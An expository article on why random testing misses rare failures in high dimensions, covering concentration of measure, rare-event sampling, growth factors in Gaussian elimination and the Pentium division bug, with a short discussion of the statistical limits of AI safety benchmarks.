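# Random test inputs and rare failures: concentration of measure and the evaluation of neural networks

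## What random tests can show, and what high dimension does to them

Random testing means running a system on randomly drawn inputs and counting how often it fails. Engineers use it on computer chips, numerical software, self-driving cars and neural networks, mostly because it takes little effort and needs no theory of where the faults lie. The statistics behind it are long established and sound, but random tests can miss failures when each input consists of very many numbers, such as an image with a million pixels or a matrix with ten thousand entries. Random draws of such inputs tend to resemble one another, a tendency mathematicians call concentration of measure. A system can then pass millions of random tests even though inputs that break it lie close to the ones it passed. A search that uses some information about the system may find those inputs in a few steps.

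The failure region is the set of inputs on which the system does what it must not do. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, use the usual definition from reliability engineering, in which the system is a function that returns a number for every input and fails when that number exceeds a threshold. The failure probability, p, is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution lands in the failure region. The distribution has to be stated because p depends on both it and the system, whereas the failure region depends only on the system. The same program with the same bugs can have a p of one in ten under one distribution and one in a billion under another.

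Two kinds of distribution matter most. The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. For an AI agent, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) takes it to be a fixed distribution over tasks, prompts and states of the environment. Usually nobody can write this distribution down, and at best there are logs of past inputs. A generic distribution is a mathematical one, chosen because a computer can draw millions of samples from it. The usual example is the standard normal vector, whose coordinates are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

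### Counting failures

Random sampling, or Monte Carlo, means testing on inputs drawn independently from a stated distribution and counting the failures. If the failure probability is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. With any larger p, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So a tester who sees no failures in n tests can state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. The 95% describes the procedure, in that a tester who always reasons this way will state a false bound at most one time in twenty.

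Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to a medical audience in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later recommended it to surgeons, who tend to take a run of operations without a complication as evidence that a technique is safe. Using the exact version of the rule, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials as enough to bound the failure rate below 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001, respectively.

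Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts meant to draw harmful answers from language models. A clean run on all 520 bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, or one in 174, but it is weak evidence against rarer failures. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand prompts would still get a clean run 59% of the time, and one that misbehaves once in ten thousand would get it 95% of the time. The same prompts are much better at detecting a model that misbehaves once in a hundred, which would get a clean run only once in 200 attempts.

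All of this assumes independent trials, but test sets often violate that assumption. Prompts written from a common template tend to pass or fail together. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the set carries about as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size. The rule also requires n to be fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply when a tester repairs each fault as it turns up, watches the running count and stops when the figures look good. For that case, Li and colleagues bound the probability that the next run will contain a failure of a kind not seen before. Their bound stays valid however often the tester looks at it and whenever the tester stops.

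Putting an upper limit on p takes fewer tests than measuring it. The number of failures in n tests has variance np(1 − p), so the estimated failure rate has a relative error of about 1/√(np) when p is small, as Laub derives in *Rare-event simulation*. For a relative error of e, a tester therefore needs about 1/(p e²) samples, enough to produce about 1/e² failures. A 10% error requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. If failures occur once in a million inputs, that takes about 100 million runs. Monteiro and colleagues point out that this is infeasible when one run of an engineering simulation can take days of computing time. The 10% here is one standard error; for a 95% confidence interval that extends 10% either side of the estimate, the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives almost four times as many runs.

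Neither formula contains the dimension, the number of coordinates in an input. Each test is like a toss of a biased coin, and the arithmetic is the same whether the input has one coordinate or ten thousand. This gives random sampling a major advantage over testing inputs on a regular grid. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) note in *Mathematics of Data Science* that a grid with a spacing of 0.01 takes 100 points on a unit interval and 10 billion in a five-dimensional cube. Random sampling avoids this growth because it does not require covering the space. It estimates the probability of the failure region but gives no information about how far away that region is.

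### Why high-dimensional inputs resemble one another

In high dimension, random inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution nearly all have about the same length. The squared length of such a vector in d dimensions is a sum of d independent squares, each averaging 1, so it averages d, and the length should be near √d. Bandeira and colleagues prove that the length has a mean between √(d − 1) and √d and a variance of at most 1 in every dimension. The variance bound follows from the Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a smooth function of a normal vector by its average squared slope, because length has slope 1 everywhere except at the origin. In 10,000 dimensions, practically every draw has a length of about 100, give or take one or two.

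This happens even though the normal density is highest at the origin, because there is very little volume near the origin. Bandeira and colleagues illustrate this with peeling an orange. In d dimensions, a ball of radius 1 − ε holds only a fraction (1 − ε)^d of the volume of a ball of radius 1. If the peel of a 10,000-dimensional orange is one thousandth of the radius thick, removing it leaves less than one part in 20,000 of the orange's volume.

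Length is one case of a general theorem. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never changes f by more than that distance. For any such function of a standard normal vector x, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more is at most 2 exp(−t²/2). *Asymptotically optimal private estimation under mean square loss* (2017) credits the result to Sudakov and Tsirel'son and, separately, to Borell. With t = 5, the bound is 7.5 in a million. The 1-Lipschitz functions include the largest coordinate of x, the distance from x to any fixed set, and the greatest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector, taken as a function of the matrix's entries. The last example is one reason random matrices make such uniform test problems. The average of the d coordinates varies even less, because moving x by some distance changes the average by at most 1/√d times that distance.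 In 10,000 dimensions, the probability that the average differs from zero by more than 0.05 is therefore at most 7.5 in a million.

Again, the bound does not depend on d. The inputs have length √d, while a 1-Lipschitz measurement of them still varies by only a few units, so the variation shrinks towards zero relative to the size of the inputs as d grows.

Two independent draws in 10,000 dimensions are almost exactly at right angles and about 141 units apart, farther from each other than either is from the origin. Yet almost any measurement that changes no faster than its input moves gives nearly the same reading on all the draws, so the ten-millionth adds very little to the first few. If a function can change L times as fast as its input moves, the theorem allows deviations L times as large. A system that jumps abruptly from right to wrong is not Lipschitz at all, so the theorem does not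 cover it. The theorem also concerns normal vectors. Versions exist for points on a sphere and for various other distributions, but photographs and sentences are not normal vectors, and how much of the geometry carries over to them has to be checked case by case.

### A system that fails beyond a plane

In one example simple enough to work out completely, a system takes a vector x of 10,000 numbers as input and fails when w·x > 5. The vector w is fixed and has length 1, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The failure region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

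If x is drawn from the standard normal distribution, then w·x is a single standard normal number in any dimension, because w has length 1. The failure probability p is the chance that this number exceeds 5, which is about 2.9 in 10 million. A tester who runs a million random inputs will see no failure three times out of four. When that happens, the tester will correctly report that p is below 3 in a million.

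For any input that passed, w·x almost certainly lies within two or three units of zero, so the boundary of the failure region is about 5 units away. The input has length 100, so a change of about 5% of its length in the right direction makes the system fail. If the entries of w are all of equal size, each is 0.01 in magnitude, and the change moves every coordinate by only 0.05, while coordinates ordinarily vary by about 1. This holds for nearly every input, because the distance to the failure region is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input and so is nearly the same on every draw.

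The following figures are for the same system with different numbers of inputs.

| Dimension | Failure probability | Typical length of an input | Typical distance to failure | Distance as a share of length | Step needed in a typical random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 in 10 million | about 1 | 5 | 500% | 5 |
| 100 | 2.9 in 10 million | 10 | 5 | 50% | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 in 10 million | 100 | 5 | 5% | about 500 |
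| 1,000,000 | 2.9 in 10 million | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | about 5,000 |

In one dimension a failing input is a freak, five times larger than anything ordinary. In a million dimensions it is an ordinary input with a slight tilt. The failure probability has not moved, and a count of failures cannot tell the two situations apart. (The half-space is actually the kindest case. By the isoperimetric inequality, no other failure region of the same probability keeps normal inputs farther away from it.)

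The last column shows why testing small random changes to the inputs helps so little. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, so a step along it typically moves the input towards the boundary by only a hundredth of the step's length. Suppose an input has w·x = 0 and we add normal noise with standard deviation 0.05 to each coordinate. The noise has a length of about 5, which would be enough to reach the boundary if it pointed straight at it, but the chance that it causes a failure is below exp(−5,000). Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, find the same pattern across theoretical work on image classifiers, where the gap between random and worst-case changes can grow with the square root of the dimension. They conclude that stress-testing an AI system against purely random attacks is not sufficient.

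A directed search is any method that uses feedback or structure to look for failures, and the methods available depend on what the tester can observe. A tester who can compute the slope of w·x can read off w at once. One who can only run the system, but sees the value of w·x each time, can recover w in 10,001 runs by nudging one coordinate after another, whereas random sampling needs about 3.5 million runs on average to find a single failure. If the system reports only "pass" or "fail", nudging a typical input reveals nothing about w, because every nudged copy passes. A crude method still works on this particular system, since 31% of inputs fail when they are drawn with ten times the usual spread. A search that optimises for failure is usually called adversarial. The worst case is the most damaging input in an allowed set, however improbable.

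### Sampling where the failures are

A directed search finds failing inputs but doesn't show how common they are. Importance sampling can estimate that. The tester draws inputs from a second distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure by the input's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the second. On average, the weights correct exactly for sampling from the second distribution, provided it can produce every failure that the original can.

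For the half-space, we can shift the mean of the normal distribution from the origin to the point 5w, so that about half of the draws fail. A draw x has weight exp(12.5 − 5 w·x), which is about 3.7 in a million for an input just over the boundary. The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the failing draws, divided by the total number of draws.

The average squared weight of a draw, with passing draws counted as zero, equals exp(25) times the probability that a standard normal number exceeds 10. That probability is 7.62 × 10⁻²⁴. Ramos uses it in *Exponential Tilting, Concentration, and Convex Duality* to show how plain sampling can fail: none of 10 million draws exceeds 10, so the estimate is zero. Multiplying the probability by exp(25) gives an average squared weight of 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, or 6.7 p². Subtracting p² leaves a variance of 5.7 p² per draw, so 1,000 draws give a relative error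 of √(5.7/1,000), about 7.5%. By the formula 1/(p e²), plain sampling would need about 600 million draws to match that error.

Knowing w reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of 600,000. Without knowing w, one could simply widen the distribution. This produces many failures, but in 10,000 dimensions the widened draws look nothing like the original ones, and their weights are of the order of exp(−470,000), so any estimate built on them is effectively zero. A partly correct shift is more misleading, because its estimate looks accurate. Suppose the system also fails when w·x is below −5. The true failure probability doubles, but draws centred on 5w will never reach the second region, so 1,000 of them will give half the right answer with an apparent error of 7.5%. Much of the practical work is therefore in finding a good sampling distribution. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact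 Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a NASA project on autonomous systems, Lipkis and Agogino train an adversary by reinforcement learning to cause failures, build the sampling distribution from what it has learned, and then reweight the draws.

Multilevel splitting does not require the tester to know the direction. It estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. In the half-space example, the tester might set thresholds for w·x at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 before the final 5. One draw in ten passes the first threshold. The tester copies those draws and makes small random moves from each copy that preserve the original distribution, rejecting any move that falls back below the threshold. About one in ten of the resulting population lies above the second threshold, and the tester repeats the process at each level. Six factors of 0.1 and a last one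 of 0.29 multiply to 2.9 in 10 million. With 1,000 inputs at each level, the method takes about 7,000 inputs, plus extra evaluations for the random moves, and has an error of about 24% in the ideal case where the copies become fully independent. Monteiro and colleagues list several related methods, under names such as subset sampling, that all move step by step closer to the failure region. The system must give a graded score that shows how close each input came to failing, because a bare pass or fail result provides no intermediate thresholds.

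### Two faults and two questions

A random test that finds no failures can mislead in two ways. The tester may have drawn too few samples from the right distribution, or may have sampled from the wrong distribution, in which case more samples would hardly help. Kaur calls the corresponding requirements statistical sufficiency and distributional validity.

The half-space shows that even a small shift in the inputs can make the second fault serious. Suppose the tester uses standard normal inputs, but the inputs in deployment have their mean shifted by 3 units along w. Their typical length rises from 100 to 100.05, a change far smaller than the ordinary spread between draws. Their failure probability rises from 2.9 in 10 million to 2.3%, a factor of about 80,000. A billion more standard normal tests would only give a more precise estimate of the first probability, which is the wrong one for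 deployment. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which the failures lie in a region where test inputs almost never fall and deployment inputs almost always do. A system can then pass a test of any length and still fail on nearly every real input. Without some assumption linking the two distributions, a result on one gives no bound on failures under the other. Where the link is known, reweighting can correct for the mismatch, and Li and colleagues extend their bound on unseen failures to such cases.

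Kaur tried to measure the gap for language models. On a word-based similarity scale, prompts from two public safety benchmarks scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against about 9,000 real user queries. This is decent evidence that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. It does not show whether they resemble real attacks, as their designers meant them to, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

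Drawing too few samples is a more ordinary problem. The remedy is to run more tests, because tests drawn from the deployment distribution eventually give the correct failure rate. When 1/(p e²) tests are too many to run, the alternative is importance sampling or splitting.

Whether a system can be made to fail is a separate question from how often it fails on random inputs, and it matters whenever someone chooses the inputs deliberately. The half-space system fails on only about one in 3.5 million random inputs, but a 5% change to almost any input can make it fail. The Stanford AI Lab's account of safety validation distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. In the half-space, the most likely failure, meaning the one with the highest probability density, is the point 5w. Its length is 5, whereas the failures that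 would occur in use have length about 100, as typical inputs do. The point 5w is still the right centre for importance sampling.

The answers do not convert into each other easily. One failing input found by search proves that failure is possible but leaves p unknown. An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because the rule of three does not apply to it. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last, has run only one trial. The strength of that trial as evidence depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against a system known to be faulty and how often it succeeds against a sound one. If those rates were 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful search would favor the system being sound as strongly as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark would favor a harm rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000. If the rates were equal, the search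 would provide no evidence either way.

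## Random matrices as tests of Gaussian elimination

Developers of matrix software usually test it on random matrices, most often with independent standard normal entries. In *Eigenvalue Roulette and Random Test Matrices*, Edelman considers this reasonable because random matrices take no effort to generate and may well expose programming errors. But Edelman argues that random matrices are very special, and that it is a mistake to think of them as typical. They also become more predictable as they get larger.

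The greatest factor by which an n × n matrix of standard normal entries stretches any vector, its 2-norm, is very nearly 2√n. Its spectral radius, the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue, is near √n, and about √(2n/π) of its eigenvalues are real. At n = 10,000, practically every draw has a 2-norm of about 200, a spectral radius of about 100 and about 80 real eigenvalues. The 2-norm varies little between draws because it is a 1-Lipschitz function of the entries, so the concentration of measure described earlier applies. Drawing the entries uniformly from an interval, or as random signs, gives essentially the same results after rescaling, so switching between these generators adds little variety to the tests.

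A test on random matrices can leave out those with only real eigenvalues, which include the symmetric matrices common in applications. Edelman gives the probability that an n × n matrix of independent standard normal entries has only real eigenvalues as 2 to the power −n(n − 1)/4, which is one in 16,384 for n = 8 and about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for n = 50. A bug that appeared only when every eigenvalue was real would almost certainly go undetected in any feasible number of random tests at n = 50.

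### How elimination can lose digits

Gaussian elimination is the standard way to solve n linear equations in n unknowns, written Ax = b. The algorithm subtracts multiples of the first row of A from the rows below it, so that the first unknown disappears from them. It then does the same with the second row, and so on, until A has become a matrix U with only zeros below the diagonal. The last equation now contains a single unknown, so the algorithm solves it first and works upwards to find the others.

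At each step, Gaussian elimination divides by one entry, called the pivot, and a tiny pivot produces enormous multipliers. The usual remedy is partial pivoting. Before each step, the algorithm finds the entry of largest magnitude at or below the pivot position in the current column and swaps its row into that position, so no multiplier is larger than 1 in magnitude. Urschel (2026) notes in *On the Growth Factor of Random Matrices* that the general solvers in Python's NumPy library, MATLAB and Julia use this method.

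Computers normally carry about 16 significant digits and round after every operation. If the entries become very large during elimination, the rounding errors grow with them and can overwhelm the answer. The growth factor, ρ, measures this growth as the largest magnitude in U divided by the largest magnitude in A, although some authors also count the matrices produced on the way to U. In 1961 the numerical analyst James Wilkinson bounded the relative error of the solution by the product of the machine precision, a polynomial in n, the condition number of A, and ρ. The condition number describes how sensitive the exact solution is to small changes in the data, so it affects every method. Spielman and Yu (2026), in *Large Growth Happens*, single out the growth factor as the term that can make elimination with partial pivoting lose accuracy.

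Each step of elimination subtracts a multiplier times an entry of the pivot row from another entry. Since the multiplier is at most 1, the largest entry can at most double. There are n − 1 steps, so ρ is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹. For every n, Wilkinson also found a matrix that reaches this limit. The 4 × 4 matrix works out as follows.

| Row | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
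| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 0, 2 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0, −1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 4 |
| 4 | −1, −1, −1, 1 | 0, −1, −1, 2 | 0, 0, −1, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 8 |

Every pivot is 1 and every entry below it is −1, so no rows change places and each step adds the pivot row to the rows beneath. This doubles the last entry in each of those rows, and the growth factor is 2³ = 8.

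A growth factor of 8 is harmless, but at n = 60 the same pattern gives 2⁵⁹, about 6 × 10¹⁷, which is large enough for rounding errors to ruin a 16-digit calculation. Driscoll and Maki (2007), in *Searching for Rare Growth Factors Using Multicanonical Monte Carlo Methods*, solved a 60 × 60 system of this kind in MATLAB with a relative error of 34%. The condition number was only 27, which would explain the loss of just one or two digits, so the large error came from the algorithm.

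The failure also doesn't require entries of exactly 1 and −1. Trefethen (2026), in *Instability of Gaussian Elimination Is Exponentially Rare (Proof of Partial Result)*, gives a 50 × 50 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and in the last column and −0.9 everywhere below the diagonal. Entries in the last column grow by a factor of 1.9 per step, reaching about 5 × 10¹³. For a typical right-hand side b, elimination loses about 12 of the 16 digits, while two slower standard methods (QR factorization and the singular value decomposition) solve the same system almost to full precision. Perturbing the entries by about 10⁻¹⁴ doesn't prevent the failure.

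### What random matrices show

In the 1940s several mathematicians, including John von Neumann, expected rounding errors to make Gaussian elimination useless for large systems. Since then people have used it on trillions of systems, some with tens of thousands of unknowns, and Trefethen knows of only three published reports of instability in applications. In 1990 Trefethen and Robert Schreiber tried to explain why instability is so rare by studying random matrices.

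Experiments with random matrices were reassuring. Driscoll and Maki describe one from a 1997 textbook by Trefethen and David Bau that used a million random matrices of dimension 8, 16 and 32. The largest growth factor was 11.99, compared with theoretical maxima of 128, 32,768 and about 2 billion for the three sizes, and only two matrices had growth as large as n. Growth seemed to increase roughly as √n, and larger experiments have supported this. Urschel drew 7,500 matrices at each of five sizes from 64 to 16,384 and found that ρ/√n stays small and seems to vary less as n increases. At the largest size √n is 128, and growth of that amount corresponds to a loss of about two digits.

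Random sampling also quickly shows that partial pivoting is better than no pivoting on matrices of this kind. Without pivoting, typical growth is of order n^(3/2), and the tail is heavy. Urschel proves that for large n the probability of growth above x·n^(3/2) approaches 1 − exp(−0.376/x), and a million samples at n = 64 fit this formula to within 0.3 percentage points. By the formula, about one 64 × 64 matrix in 270 has a growth factor above 51,000. A tester would see growth that large within a few hundred draws, but nothing like it with partial pivoting.

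### A walk into the tail

A million draws are too few to measure probabilities much below one in a million. To measure smaller ones, Driscoll and Maki used multicanonical Monte Carlo, a relative of importance sampling that comes from statistical physics. They divided the range of growth factors into bins and aimed to sample every bin equally often, which requires weighting each bin by the inverse of its probability. Those probabilities were what they were trying to find, so they started with equal weights, ran the sampler, raised the weights of the bins it had rarely reached, and repeated.

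The sampler is a random walk through the space of matrices. At each step it adds a small random change to the current matrix, then accepts or rejects the result using the current estimates of how common the old and new bins are. It readily accepts moves towards rarer growth factors and tends to reject moves back towards common ones. Like multilevel splitting, the method needs only a graded score, here ρ, to guide it.

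They made twelve runs for each of the dimensions 8, 16 and 32, with different rules for restarting the walk. Each run had 70 rounds of a million matrices. The estimates agreed closely down to probabilities of about 10⁻¹², and mostly agreed at smaller probabilities too. For 8 × 8 matrices, they put the probability of a growth factor of 40, which loses less than two digits of accuracy, at about 10⁻²⁰. Finding such a matrix by plain sampling, at one matrix per second, would take roughly a thousand times the age of the universe.

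One run on 8 × 8 matrices ended at a matrix with a growth factor of nearly 100, where the maximum possible is 128. Ignoring signs, the entries in the last column of its U were about 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 26, 50 and 100. This is an imperfect version of Wilkinson's doubling pattern, which the walk reached using only growth factors as a guide.

Driscoll and Maki acknowledge that such results are not rigorous. The method assumes that the extremely rare cases lie close to the less rare ones. If an isolated family of bad matrices existed far from the path of the walk, all twelve runs could agree and still miss it. None of the runs reached the bin with the maximum growth factor, even though Wilkinson's matrix shows that the bin isn't empty.

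### What mathematicians proved in 2026

These experiments led to two different beliefs about the tail. One was a conjecture that Trefethen announced in 1995 and later backed with a $1,000 prize. He conjectured that for any positive ε and M, the probability that the growth factor ρ of a random n×n matrix exceeds n^(1/2+ε) is below n⁻ᴹ for all sufficiently large n. In other words, the probability of growth noticeably above √n falls faster than any inverse power of n.

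The other belief was that the probability falls exponentially as ρ increases, roughly like exp(−cρ) for some constant c. Trefethen and Schreiber wrote that "Experiments leave little doubt that the tail decays exponentially". Sankar, Spielman and Teng proposed a looser version, in which the ρ in the exponent is raised to a fixed power. Driscoll and Maki fitted curves of this looser type, with powers of 0.49 for n = 8, 0.42 for n = 16 and 0.41 for n = 32.

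Proofs took decades. In 2004 Sankar showed that growth is rarely above n^(c log n) for some constant c, a bound that increases faster than any fixed power of n. Huang and Tikhomirov (2024), in *Average-case analysis of the Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting*, were the first to prove that growth rarely exceeds some fixed power of n, though they did not determine the power. Their theorem implies that elimination on a random matrix typically loses a number of bits proportional to log n, whereas Sankar's bound allowed a loss proportional to log² n.

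In October 2026 Urschel proved Trefethen's conjecture. For every α > 0 there is a constant C such that, once n is large enough, ρ exceeds √n·exp(C√(log n)) with probability less than n⁻ᵅ. The conjecture follows because exp(C√(log n)) is eventually smaller than n^ε for every ε > 0. The exponent 1/2 is also correct, because log ρ / log n converges to 1/2 in probability. At the same time, Trefethen released a partial proof from 2015 that covers only the bottom right entry of U.

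A few weeks later Spielman and Yu disproved the belief in exponential decay, including the looser version that Spielman had helped to propose. They showed that for n of at least 122 and ρ above 100√n log n, up to a limit that is itself exponential in n,

P(growth ≥ ρ) ≥ exp(−710 · log²(ρ/√n) · log n).

The exponent in the bound contains the square of a logarithm of ρ, whereas an exponential tail would have ρ itself. For n = 1,000 and a growth factor of a million, a tail of exp(−ρ) gives exp(−1,000,000), while the lower bound is exp(−527,000). At a growth factor of a billion, the exponential tail gives exp(−1,000,000,000), while the lower bound is about exp(−1,460,000). Spielman and Yu conclude that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of ρ is normal, describes the tail better than an exponential one.

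The two 2026 theorems are compatible. Setting ρ = n^(1/2+ε) makes the lower bound n^(−710ε² log² n). Since log² n grows without limit, this is eventually smaller than any fixed inverse power of n, as Urschel's theorem requires. Trefethen's paper uses "exponentially" in its title and defines it to mean rarer than any inverse power of n. The instability is exponentially rare in that sense, although the tail does not decay exponentially in ρ.

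The shape arises because growth multiplies from step to step. A step can at most double the largest entry, so reaching a growth factor of 2ᵏ takes at least k bad steps. Spielman and Yu show that a modest multiple of k bad steps is enough. Near the end of the elimination, when d rows are left, the remaining columns behave like independent normal vectors with a shared covariance matrix. With probability about n^(−cd), for some constant c, the next step raises the largest variance in any direction by a factor of at least 1.4. A run of d such steps raises it by a factor of at least 1.4ᵈ, and the probabilities multiply to roughly n^(−cd²). Making the entries ten times larger therefore takes only about 14 more bad steps, however large they already are.

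### How the samples misled

The experiments were accurate about the growth factors they covered, but they misled people who extrapolated the curve beyond that range. If the probability of exceeding ρ had the shape exp(−c log² x), where x is ρ/√n, its logarithm at x = 2, 3 and 4 would be −0.48c, −1.21c and −1.92c. The drops are 0.73c and 0.71c, so on the usual plot, with probability on a logarithmic scale, these points lie almost on a straight line, as they would if the decay were exponential. The curve flattens only at larger x. At x = 100, increasing x by one lowers the logarithm by 0.09c, about an eighth as much as between 2 and 4.

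For n = 32, the range from x = 2 to x = 4 corresponds to growth factors between 11 and 23. The largest value among Trefethen and Bau's million matrices was 11.99. If the true tail follows the log-normal shape this close to its centre, which nobody has proved, plain sampling stopped where the curve looks most like an exponential. The rare-event sampling reached much larger growth factors, but only for matrices of dimension 32 or less, to which the new theorem does not apply. Its fitted powers were still all well below 1, which suggested a tail heavier than an exponential.

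More computing would not have settled the shape of the tail. At n = 1,000, the theorem starts to apply at a growth factor of about 22,000, where it guarantees a probability of around 10⁻⁹¹⁰⁰⁰. The constant 710 is far from the best possible, and the true probability may be much larger, but establishing the tail's shape this far out still requires a proof. Forecasts of rare failures in language models face the same difficulty because they also extend a fitted tail past the data.

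A related belief about worst cases had already proved false in the same field. Complete pivoting, a slower variant, searches the whole remaining matrix for each pivot. Wilkinson remarked in 1961 that nobody had found a matrix whose growth factor under this method reached 8, and a conjecture arose that the growth factor could never exceed n. Shah and Urschel (2026), in *Entry Growth in Gaussian Elimination*, report that Nicholas Gould found a counterexample in dimension 13 in 1991. They also prove that the worst-case growth factor eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

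Spielman and Yu do not see their theorem as a reason to give up partial pivoting, because it does not make large growth likely. But it does limit how far a typical random matrix can be from one with large growth. The distance from a random matrix to a fixed set is a 1-Lipschitz function, so a set of probability p must lie, on average, within about √(2 log(1/p)) of a random matrix. For n = 100,000 and a growth factor of 10¹², the theorem guarantees a probability of only exp(−3.9 million), but that is enough to make the average distance at most 2,800. The random matrix, treated as a vector of 10 billion entries, has length about 100,000. Nearly every random matrix of this size is therefore close to one with a growth factor of 10¹², within about 3% of the random matrix's length, although no feasible number of random draws would produce such a matrix.

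### Do random matrices explain the practical record?

Trefethen argues that Gaussian elimination is reliable in practice because the matrices that make it unstable occupy a very small region, not because real problems have special properties that keep them out of it. Trillions of problems from thousands of applications, over half a century, could have avoided the region only if it were very small, and random matrices show that it is. Their behaviour therefore explains the reliability of elimination in practice, but it could not have implied it, since matrices in applications are not drawn from a normal distribution and unstable ones might have arisen exceptionally often. Trefethen compares the result to the ideal gas law, whose justification is statistical but overwhelming.

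There is also some evidence of a mechanism. Trefethen and Schreiber observed that, for many kinds of starting matrix, the entries begin to resemble those of a random normal matrix after a few steps of elimination. If this held generally, results about random normal matrices would carry over to many others, but Trefethen does not claim that it does.

The argument is persuasive for dense matrices with no special pattern. It is weaker when it extends results from the normal distribution to other distributions. If the probability density of the matrices in some application is never more than K times the normal density, their failure probability is at most K times as large. But in a space of n² dimensions, K can be so large that this bound is useless. For sparse matrices, which consist mostly of exact zeros, no such K exists, because a normal distribution produces exact zeros with probability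 zero.

The known failures come from structured problems of this sort. Stephen Wright reported one class in 1993, from two-point boundary value problems (differential equations with conditions at both ends of an interval). The matrices have at most three non-zero entries per row, and Shah and Urschel give their growth as approaching 2^(n/2). Leslie Foster described another class in 1994, from Volterra integral equations. MathWorks' *Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting* says that Foster's equations modelled population dynamics, and that the blow-up in both classes happens in the last few columns of U, much as in Wilkinson's example. The third report Trefethen lists, by Liu and Russell, also concerns boundary value problems.

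Sparsity alone gives little protection against growth. Shah and Urschel construct matrices with at most three non-zero entries in every row and column whose growth factor is φⁿ⁻¹, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. For n = 100 that is about 5 × 10²⁰, enough to lose all 16 digits of double precision. If every row and column has at most two non-zero entries, the growth factor cannot exceed 2.

Smoothed analysis adds a little random noise to an arbitrary matrix, and aims to bridge the gap between random matrices and real ones. For a matrix with a 2-norm of at most 1 and normal noise of size ε in every entry, Urschel proves that growth is very rarely more than a power of n times ε^(−2.89 log log n). Moderately large noise therefore nearly always destroys a bad example. For noise of size 10⁻¹⁴ and n = 50, however, the second factor alone is above 10⁵⁰, so the theorem is consistent with Trefethen's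 example, which survives perturbations of that size. The theorem also does not apply to sparse problems whose zeros are exact, because its noise changes the zeros too.

Even among dense random matrices, typical growth depends on how the matrix is generated. Higham (2020), in *Randsvd Matrices with Large Growth Factors*, describes a family whose growth is about n/(4 log n), well above √n for large n. These matrices are close to random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. With high probability, a random orthogonal matrix has only small entries, and so does its inverse, which is its transpose. The last pivot is the reciprocal of an entry of the inverse, so it must be large. This argument holds for any pivoting strategy. At n = 10,000 the formula gives a growth factor of about 270, against about 100 for normal entries. The larger factor loses less than one extra digit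 of accuracy, so the method remains reliable, but tests with only normal entries would have given the wrong typical growth for this family.

In any single calculation, the user can check the growth directly instead of relying on a distribution. Elimination produces U, and finding its largest entry takes about n² comparisons, compared with roughly n³ operations for the elimination itself. Driscoll and Maki mention that some of the solvers in LAPACK, a standard library for such calculations, return the growth factor along with the solution. If the growth factor is large, the user can solve the system again by QR factorization.

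## Random tests of chips and programs

Gaussian elimination's rare failures occur in spaces of thousands of dimensions, but random tests can miss a failure just as easily when the input is only two numbers. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give a wrong answer to about one in 9 billion random divisions. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Intel and IBM largely agreed on how the bug worked, but their estimates of how often it would affect an ordinary user differed by a factor of about 400,000.

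### Five wrong entries in a table

The Pentium divides by a method called SRT, after the initials of its three inventors. It resembles long division in base 4, with one digit of the quotient per step. The digits can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so a negative digit can make up for an earlier one that was slightly too large. The chip can therefore choose each digit q using only the first few bits of the divisor d and of the current remainder p, which it uses to look up q in a table with 2,048 entries. The next remainder is 4(p − qd).

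The method tolerates only small misjudgements. If every digit from some step onwards were 2, they would add up to 2(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 8/3, so the chip can finish correctly only while p lies between −8d/3 and 8d/3. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains that five table entries near the upper limit should have held 2 but held 0. When a division reads one of these entries, the chip subtracts nothing, the remainder grows to about 10d, and later digits cannot correct the quotient.

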